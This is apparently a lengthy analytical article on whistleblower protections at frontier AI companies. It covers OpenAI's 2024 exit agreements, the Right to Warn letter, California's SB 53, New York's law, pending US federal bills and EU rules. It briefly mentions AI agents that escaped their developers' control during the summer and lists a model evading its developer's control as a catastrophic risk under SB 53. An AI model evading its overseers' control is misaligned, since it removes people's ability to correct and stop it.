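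Insiders could help check the answers to most of these questions. An outside evaluator knows what access she received, but usually not what the company held back. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the Office has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's escaped agents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

The Office has few people to follow up on what it learns. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. The 2026 amendment has since made the Office responsible for supervising AI systems on the largest platforms and those that model developers build themselves. In answers published by the Council of the EU, the Commission estimated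 that leaving this work to the member states would have required the equivalent of 117 full-time staff across the EU. Mätzler notes that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Only three people receive whistleblower reports, which is good for confidentiality, but a surge after a major incident could easily overwhelm them.

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not published how many reports the tool had received, how many it had investigated or how often it had met its deadlines. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to national authorities, where these are available centrally, but places no such duty on EU bodies. If the numbers are very small, the Office may have good reason to withhold them, since even a total could help a company guess whether one of its employees had reported it. A yearly figure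 for missed deadlines would carry much less risk and would let potential whistleblowers judge whether the Office keeps its promises.

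## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could easily have thought their contracts forbade them to use a reporting channel, which would have made the channel of little use to them. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed on 17 May that the company had departing staff sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose equity they had already earned. Five days later Vox, the news site Piper wrote for, published a second article based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, along with some of the documents themselves.

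### What departing staff signed

OpenAI (2024) sent people who resigned a letter and a contract called a General Release. Most of the letter covered routine matters: the last pay cheque, the return of laptops and health insurance. It also required anyone with vested "units", the company's share-like form of equity, to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". The General Release became void unless the employee signed it within seven days, so in practice the deadline was a week.

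Companies often pay departing staff for promises of this kind. Under the first clause of the General Release, all the employee received was permission to keep the units she had already earned. In return she accepted these terms:

- **Non-disparagement.** She would make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The clause has no end date and no exception for true statements. It also protects the company's officers, investors and lawyers.
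- **Secrecy about the agreement.** She would keep its terms confidential "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but if her mother repeated the terms to a friend, she herself would be liable.
- **Confidentiality.** She would disclose no proprietary information without written consent from the chief operating officer. The examples of such information include staffing, policies and even "philosophies".
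- **Release of claims.** She gave up almost every legal claim arising from events up to that day, including claims for whistleblowing and retaliation.
- **Enforcement.** If she broke the main promises, OpenAI could recover her units, damages and its lawyers' fees. Disputes would go to private arbitration in San Francisco under Californian law.

The non-disparagement clause was open to some interpretation. A former evaluator who published a dry technical paper on the weaknesses of a safety test could argue that the paper was not calculated to harm anyone's reputation, but she would risk losing her equity if that argument failed.

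The secrecy clause made the rest of the agreement much more effective. Piper reported that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was silent because she was content or because she had signed, and job applicants could not find out what terms they would face on leaving.

On paper, the General Release did not forbid an employee to report to the US authorities. An exception let her file charges with state or federal agencies, give them information and take part in their investigations, although she waived any money she might recover as a result. She also kept her rights under US labour law to act together with colleagues, and could speak about sexual harassment. However, the exception for reporting to agencies was in a clause about lawsuits, several pages before the demand for the chief operating officer's consent.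 The General Release also did not change the separate confidentiality agreement she had signed on joining. Few engineers could have worked out in a week how these provisions fitted together.

### Two ways to use the equity

At the time, OpenAI was a private company worth about $80 billion. Current and former employees could normally sell their units only in a "tender offer", an event in which the company allows them to sell. This gave OpenAI two ways to put pressure on them.

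OpenAI could threaten to cancel departing employees' vested equity units. According to Vox, the founding documents of the holding company that handles the equity said that leavers would lose their vested units if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The documents also let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". When one leaver asked for two more weeks to review the papers, a company representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

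OpenAI could also let former employees keep their units but prevent them from selling them. One former employee refused to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents that would exclude anyone who did not sign from future tender offers. A company that uses this method can still truthfully say it has never taken back anyone's equity, although units that cannot be sold are worth little to an owner who needs the money.

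Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts a conversation with a lawyer who drafts employment agreements. This lawyer thought that people who receive equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but objected to the seven-day deadline and to the use of a "release of claims" to impose permanent silence. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI always extended the deadline when someone challenged it, which helped only the people who did so.

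### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. He explained that he was "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI generally smarter than humans). He would not sign the General Release, although nearly $2 million in equity was at stake, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

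If he had signed, he would have kept the units but could not safely have told the public why he left. He refused, and so kept the right to criticise the company and to mention that the agreement existed. The confidentiality agreement from his first day still barred him from revealing the company's secrets. He was therefore prepared to lose most of his family's wealth for the freedom to state opinions and discuss information that was already public.

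Vox writes that most former employees gave in under the pressure. This fits the evidence better than Mowshowitz's claim that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, which is probably too strong. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online list of what former staff have said about their obligations, mentions several people who report that they never signed. One former employee commented there that he had left before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to lose.

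Equity gives a company the most power over its longest-serving employees, who usually know the most. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after only four months, with a public warning about extinction. His shares would have started to vest after six months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and he said that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. The same warning would have cost a colleague with five years of vested shares far more money if her contract had resembled OpenAI's.

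### The company's response

In OpenAI's first reply, shortly after Piper's article appeared, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company saw this as a change of policy. When Piper asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, but admitted that its exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

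The documents that Vox obtained make the apology harder to accept. Altman had signed the holding company's founding documents in April 2023, Kwon had signed the letter about the 60 days, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the General Release. These signatures don't prove that the executives read every page, but Mowshowitz points out that Lightcap signed one of these releases as late as 29 April 2024, around the time when, by Kwon's account, the company had already found the problem. OpenAI did not answer Vox's question about whether Altman's statement contradicted his signature.

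After apologising, the company removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and, on 23 May, wrote to former staff. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and was releasing a majority of past employees from the clause. Some recipients confirmed this publicly, including Beth Barnes, head of the AI evaluation organisation METR.

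Several restrictions remained. The release did not cover "mutual" agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Senior employees, who may know the most, are the most likely to have negotiated such terms. Confidentiality duties also stayed in force. OpenAI said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price in tender offers "regardless of where they work" and that it did not expect this to change. That statement covers someone who joins a competitor, but it does not clearly cover someone who criticises the company in a newspaper.

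Mowshowitz also doubts that the message to former staff was legally binding, since OpenAI signed no new contracts and received nothing in return. He may be too pessimistic, because US courts can hold a company to a promise on which people have reasonably relied. But a former employee would have to win that argument against a much richer opponent, whereas a short signed amendment would have made the argument unnecessary.

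### The complaint to the securities regulator

In June 2024, anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about the agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments. They wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. The press learned of the complaint two weeks later from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican.

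The complaint also alleged that staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to give up any whistleblower reward from the government, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI whistleblowers file complaint with SEC on illegal NDAs* reports that the complaint objected to the lack of an exemption for disclosures to the SEC in the non-disparagement clauses.

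SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, as set out in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. This includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one. Allen Matkins' *What, If Anything, Impedes The SEC's Whistleblower Rule?* notes that the rule does not require any intention to impede. Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never clawed back equity was a weak defence, because a company can break the rule by making a threat it never carries out.

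The leaked General Release only partly supports the complaint. Its exception for government agencies is a fair rebuttal to the claim that staff could not talk to the SEC at all, but a weaker one to the claim about consent, because the older confidentiality agreement continued unchanged. The waiver of money is also ambiguous. Under one clause, the employee gives up any recovery if an agency pursues a claim on their behalf. Another clause mentions only recovery "from OpenAI", which may not include SEC rewards because the SEC pays those itself.

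Even a victory at the SEC would have helped only some whistleblowers. The SEC's rule protects communication about securities law. An engineer who knew that her company had rushed its tests for biological weapons risks would first have to connect this to securities law, for example by showing that the company had misled investors about safety.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the old agreements and review OpenAI's efforts to fix them, according to Reuters (*OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024). Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*).

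Grassley's staff spoke with OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and asked for records. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman with three questions to answer by 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and requested copies of the new agreements. He asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, and with what result. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Even one such request would have suggested that staff thought they needed permission, but a total of zero would have been harder to interpret, since people who fear their employer may not ask. OpenAI later published a policy for employees who want to raise concerns.

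### The same agreement under EU law

Suppose Nora worked for OpenAI in Dublin, signed the 2024 text when she left, and now tells the AI Office that the company skipped a risk assessment required by the AI Act. The contract chooses Californian law, but EU rules on employment contracts generally prevent such a choice from depriving her of the mandatory protection of the country where she worked. An Irish court would therefore probably apply the Irish version of the Directive, whose Article 24 stops contracts from waiving her rights. Assuming that she meets the Directive's conditions, the main terms would fare as follows:

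| Term | Effect on Nora's report | What the Directive leaves in force |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement | OpenAI cannot use it against the report | The ban on general criticism |
| Consent before disclosure | She needs no consent for information necessary to reveal the breach | Secrecy for everything else, such as source code |
| Recovery of equity | OpenAI cannot take her units because of the report | Recovery for unprotected criticism |
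| Release of claims | She keeps her claims for retaliation under the Directive | The release of unrelated claims, such as one for a bonus |
| Arbitration | She can take a claim for retaliation to court | Arbitration of other disputes |
| Secrecy about the agreement | She can reveal its terms where her report requires it | Secrecy in most other situations |

Nora should be protected from losing her units under the equity clause, even though a separate holding company issues them and could argue that it was never her employer. EU law defines retaliation to include indirect acts and counts past work as a work-related context, so a former employer should not avoid liability by having an affiliate cancel the units. Excluding her from a tender offer because of her report should also count, since retaliation can be an omission.

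The release of claims is less straightforward. It covers only events up to the day of signing, so it could not bar a claim over retaliation for a report that Nora made afterwards. But if OpenAI had pushed her out for reporting the problem while she was still employed, she would have signed away an existing claim. Article 24 covers "any agreement", but it can hardly forbid every settlement, because then no whistleblower could accept money to end a lawsuit. The text reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 24 No waiver of rights and remedies* (2019) mentions arbitration agreements made before a dispute, but not settlements made after one. A court could reasonably treat the General Release differently from a true settlement, because Nora received only what she had already earned.

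Nora might never challenge the contract in court. It allows her to give information to any "state or federal agency", a phrase an American lawyer would use for American authorities, and it does not mention the AI Office. If a court strikes out one term, another clause keeps the rest in force. The contract therefore looks as forbidding after August 2026 as it did in 2024. Member states must penalise people who hinder reports, and a prosecutor could argue that sending out such a contract is an attempt to do so, but that would help Nora only if she knew it before deciding to stay silent.

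Kokotajlo would have gained much less from EU law than Nora. He said that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's future behaviour, which is a judgement about the company's character rather than a report of a breach. Even under today's rules, the Directive would leave in force the promise he refused to make, which was never to criticise the company. A court might still refuse to enforce that promise under national contract law or on freedom of expression grounds, but a person deciding whether to risk $2 million could not count on it.

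### A disputed dismissal in January 2026

A company's reasons for dismissing someone can remain in question even after it removes bad clauses from its contracts. Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed its planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. Altman had announced the mode in October 2025. OpenAI dismissed her in early January, after a leave of absence, according to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report.

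TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired* also reports that OpenAI said it fired the executive for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, not for any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

The order of events fits both accounts. A company that wanted to get rid of a critic might well act within a few months of her objections, but any company would have to act if a colleague made a serious complaint against her in that time. It would help to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, whether the people who made the decision had been in dispute with her over the product, and how OpenAI had treated others accused of similar conduct.

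Under the Directive, opposing a product in a meeting would probably not count as a protected report. Telling the company's reporting channel that the product would unlawfully collect children's data might count, and OpenAI would then have to produce the discrimination complaint and the investigation to justify the dismissal. Even proof of the discrimination might not settle the case if the company normally gave a warning for similar conduct. A court would also have to be fair to the colleague who complained, who should not lose his protection at work because the person he accuses has criticised a product.

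## The Right to Warn letter and the US laws that followed

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI wrote to former staff about its non-disparagement clause, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the Right to Warn letter. They wanted staff to be free to speak about serious risks even when no company had broken the law. They addressed their demands to the companies, but legislators have since taken up parts of them. California passed a law in 2025, New York passed one and then deleted its whistleblower section, and members of Congress have made three proposals. These texts protect people who warn the authorities but not those who warn the public.

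### The signatories' argument

Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. The four signatories still at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

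The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that special forms of corporate governance would not change this. Without effective government oversight, they said, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable. But in their view, broad confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the companies themselves, and ordinary whistleblower law did little to protect employees who warned about risks that were not yet illegal.

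This was a fair description of US law in 2024. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the US has no single federal whistleblower law. The federal law that protects warnings of danger covers only government employees, while the laws for private companies mostly concern specific wrongdoing, such as fraud against shareholders. California's general law protected only reports of legal violations, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An engineer in San Francisco was therefore protected if she reported that her company was breaking wage law, but had no clear protection if she reported that its next model might help someone make a pathogen.

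### The four demands

In their first demand, the signatories asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. OpenAI's old exit agreement both forbade such criticism and penalized it through vested equity. The demand covers only "risk-related" criticism, so a company could meet it and still forbid former employees from criticizing its products for other reasons.

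Their second demand was a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" presumably means that employees can check for themselves that nobody can identify them, so a mere promise of anonymity would not be enough. The independent organisation would have been especially useful in 2024, when few regulators could judge a test for dangerous capabilities.

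The third demand was for a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff may raise concerns with the same three bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets. A researcher could then keep her job after publishing an essay arguing that her employer releases models too quickly.

The fourth and most controversial demand was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until such a process exists, they wrote, employees should remain free to go to the public.

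### Objections to the letter

An employee who is angry about safety might reveal a legitimate trade secret, such as a training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The third demand deals with this by excluding trade secrets. The fourth does not exclude them, but an employee could rarely claim that she needed to publish a training method to warn about a risk.

The security objection is harder to answer. Test results that prove a model can help design a pathogen may also show readers how to get that help. The letter mentions trade secrets and other intellectual property, but not information that is dangerous in itself. The signatories' promise to avoid unnecessary disclosure addresses part of this problem. The independent organisation would address more of it, because its experts could examine the dangerous details in private.

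A mistaken warning could also do a company a lot of damage. The letter does not require a whistleblower to have reasonable grounds for her concern. Its main safeguard is that staff should use the anonymous process first, so experts would hear most weak claims before journalists did. The later US laws and bills all require a reasonable belief, which is a sensible addition.

The signatories argued that employees limited to internal channels, such as managers, a hotline or the board, could complain only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". This is a good argument when the concern is about the company's whole strategy, but it is weaker when a junior manager has hidden a failed test and senior management would want to know.

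The letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. A company will usually think its process worked, even when an employee whose concern went unresolved disagrees. The EU's Whistleblower Directive avoids much of this dispute by setting deadlines, after which a whistleblower who has reported to the authorities may go public.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. "Large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties. In late January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted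 only OpenAI as large. That count is ten months old and relied on public information about how companies had trained their models.

SB 53 creates two levels of protection. Every employee can report a violation of the law, because California's general whistleblower statute already protects such reports. SB 53 made this right much more useful by giving companies new duties. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A data engineer who learns that her company has described a safety test it never ran can therefore report a violation, even if safety is not part of her job.

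Only a "covered employee" can use SB 53 to report a danger that breaks no rule. The law defines this as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights, if it causes injury or loss of property. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would cover only part of the safety team. Courts may have to decide which reading applies.

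The definition does not include contractors. Legislators removed them before the bill passed, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The change matters because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models to find weaknesses. The analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters.

The danger must also be very large. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk exists if a model could foreseeably and materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

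- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. A covered employee might find that a chatbot encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves, and expect a hundred of them to do so over a year. This probably would not qualify, because the harm would come from many separate conversations rather than a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the definition excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however much damage they do. It also warns that employees can seldom calculate how many people a new kind of risk could injure, and may stay silent because they cannot tell whether the risk meets the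 threshold.

The definition is broader about where the danger arises. It covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a covered employee can report danger from a model that never leaves the company. Lawyers still disagree about how far the AI Act's rules apply to such models.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

SB 53 comes closest to the letter's second demand. Large frontier developers must provide a reasonable internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. They must update the whistleblower monthly on the investigation and any action taken. At least quarterly, they must also share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

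Reports made through this process do not go to regulators or an independent organisation, and the law does not require anonymity that employees can verify. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the person who reported. If only the thirty members of a safety team can use the channel, the company may have little difficulty identifying the reporter. An employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief.

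Outside the company, a covered employee can report to California's Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline, or to a federal authority. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized yearly summary of covered employees' reports. The summaries may give outsiders their first figures on how often AI staff use such a law.

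An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must show that her report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her attorney's fees.

She can also ask for a temporary order while the case is pending, such as one that stops a dismissal from taking effect. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. This could be the most valuable remedy, because a researcher who wins her job back after three years returns to a company that has moved on to very different models.

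The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. A large developer that breaks SB 53's transparency rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The cost and publicity of a lawsuit will probably deter retaliation more than the fine will.

### New York's deleted section and its older law

In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, which included a section protecting employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's Attorney General. An amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, removed this section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The removal moved the law further from California's, although most of the other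 amendments brought it closer. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Employees in New York lost less than this suggests, because the state's general whistleblower law gives them much of the same protection. According to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*, Section 740 protects anyone who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of victims, covers former employees and individual contractors, and applies whether or not the report was part of the person's job. An evaluator who tells her supervisor that a model failed a safety test is therefore protected, even though finding such failures is her normal work.

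The main drawback is that an employee must usually try in good faith to notify her supervisor, and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem, before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows and will do nothing. These exceptions are fairly wide, but a company can still dispute whether one applied.

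A court can order reinstatement, lost pay, lawyers' fees and, if the violation was wilful, malicious or wanton, punitive damages. It can also order the employee to pay the company's legal costs if her case had no basis in law or fact. The law treats threats to contact immigration authorities as retaliation, which is useful in an industry that employs many people on visas. But, like SB 53, it protects only reports to supervisors and public bodies.

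### The federal bill and its danger standard

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the AI industry, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that supports the bill, called the people who published the Right to Warn letter "the heart and soul of accountability".

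It protects a whistleblower who reports a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. She needs only a reasonable belief that what she reports is true. She can report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, her supervisor or someone else in the company with the authority to act.

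The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have decades of experience with it. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. Teresa Chambers, a police chief, had warned that her force was too small. The court later held that the phrase covered her statement that too few officers were patrolling a parkway, so the danger does not have to be catastrophic.

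The standard would suit many warnings about AI. An engineer who finds that a model already on sale gives working instructions for a nerve agent is reporting a likely, near and serious harm. A researcher who believes that the systems of 2030 will escape human control would have a weaker claim to protection, because the court in *Chambers* gave less weight to distant or speculative harms. The letter's signatories worried about both kinds of danger, so even this bill would not protect everything they wanted to say.

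No contract or company policy could waive the rights in the bill. An employer could not require a whistleblower to go through private arbitration before seeking relief, so retaliation disputes would be more likely to become public. Exit terms like OpenAI's old ones could still stop a former employee from criticising the company on television, but not from telling Congress about a danger.

A whistleblower would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not decide within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A successful whistleblower would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

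### The gaps that supporters want to close

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but propose many amendments. They object most strongly to the condition "failure to appropriately respond", which the bill does not define and the law for federal employees does not include. They fear that a whistleblower would have to prove both that there was a danger and that the response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

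They somewhat overstate the burden of proof, since the whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief on both points. But the wording, read literally, would also leave the first warning about a danger unprotected, and that is the warning a well-run company should most want to hear. If an engineer tells her manager about a danger on the day she discovers it, nobody has yet had a chance to respond, so the company has not failed at anything. Deleting the phrase would solve both problems.

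The bill also does not cover reports of state law violations, although most US rules on advanced AI come from the states. A contractor in San Francisco who reports a breach of SB 53 might therefore have no protection under either the bill or SB 53.

The bill also leaves a gap in protection for outside evaluators. Gitau and colleagues describe researchers at independent organisations who test a company's models under an unpaid partnership. The bill would stop their own employer from dismissing them, but it probably would not stop the AI company from cutting off their access to its models, which could be just as effective a punishment.

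The bill also does not mention equity, and the courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares. If an engineer earns half her income in shares and a court counts only her salary, double back pay roughly replaces the income she lost. Gitau and colleagues would explicitly include equity and add company fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue.

They also want Congress to protect visa status, provide for temporary court orders, and adopt a rule against impeding reports, like the securities regulator's. New York already bans immigration threats and California already provides for temporary orders, so Congress would have models for both. The rule against impeding reports would let the authorities act against a contract that deters reporting before anyone relied on it. Under the present bill, a company could leave an unenforceable clause in its contracts in the hope that staff would think it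 was binding.

Finally, Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This proposal is similar to the letter's fourth demand and to the EU's rule.

### Where the federal proposals stand

None of the three federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on 15 May 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), a tracking page updated in June 2026, recorded no action after that. A letter of support from 22 groups, announced in the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, evidently did not lead to further action. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce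 it.

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already covered them. On 3 December lawmakers were still considering chip export controls for the defence bill, according to The Washington Sun, so its technology provisions were not yet final.

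The third text, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), is a discussion draft dated 2 June from the office of Representative Jay Obernolte. Its whistleblower section copies the bill's remedies and its ban on waivers but defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. Reports of danger might still qualify, because the section cross-references the law for federal employees, which protects such reports. But a company could argue that the cross-reference applies only to federal employees, and the draft's wording does not clearly rule that out.

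The draft would also bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The ban would last three years unless Congress extended it. New York's Section 740 would survive because it applies to every industry. SB 53's whistleblower rules are more vulnerable because they apply only to frontier developers, though California could argue that they regulate employment rather than development. If that argument failed, the draft would replace the clear right of California's safety staff to report catastrophic risks with an uncertain one.

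| Demand in the letter | SB 53 (in force) | New York's Section 740 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bans on risk-related criticism, no threat to vested equity | Bans contracts that block protected reports | Bans retaliation for protected reports | Contracts cannot waive the protection | Contracts cannot waive the protection |
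| Verifiably anonymous process | Anonymous internal process at large developers | None | None | None |
| Freedom to raise concerns inside and outside the company | Managers and authorities | Supervisors and public bodies | Managers, authorities and Congress | Managers, authorities and Congress |
| Protection for going public as a last resort | None | None | None | None |

### Public warnings in 2026

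Some staff spoke publicly anyway. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning of extinction, he said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. The newsletter also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. He said this as a current employee, which is the kind of openness the letter's third demand describes. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

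On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Two years earlier he had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, which asked companies to make it safe for current employees to criticise them. Leaving can make whistleblowing harder, because former employees stop seeing new test results and SB 53's definition of a covered employee does not mention them. But a resignation attracts more attention than an anonymous report to an Attorney General, and someone who has left can no longer be fired for speaking out.

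Any contracts Coxon and Robinson had signed evidently did not stop them from criticising their employers. OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers in 2024, and Coxon had left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. Confidentiality agreements normally allow people to give their opinion of how a company behaves, as both men did. But if either had published an internal test result to support his opinion, his former employer could have sued him, and none of the four US texts would have protected him.

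## What AI developers' own whistleblowing policies say

Engineers who are worried about a model usually tell their company first, so its whistleblowing policy may affect them before any statute does. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only OpenAI and Anthropic had a public whistleblowing policy by June 2026, and Anthropic's covers only breaches of its own safety framework. The other seven had published at most parts of a policy, such as a code of conduct that forbids retaliation.

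### The campaign for publication

In July 2025 more than 30 organisations and experts called on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the text that launched the campaign, asked for complete documents showing whom a policy protects, what they can report and how the company investigates. Only OpenAI had published its policy by then. It did so in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The technology news site The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

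Anthropic published its policy in December 2025. OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one on 12 January 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published theirs by June.

The Code of Practice probably had little influence on whether developers published their whistleblowing policies. It lists publication as one example of a healthy risk culture, but Google and Mistral signed the Code, and xAI signed the relevant chapter, without publishing a policy.

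There is better evidence that California's SB 53 influenced what the companies wrote. OpenAI's new policy, which appeared eleven days after the law took effect, names the law and links to the Attorney General's hotline. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was preparing a procedure for reporting any "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, which is the statute's wording. SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous channel, but it doesn't require them to publish their policies.

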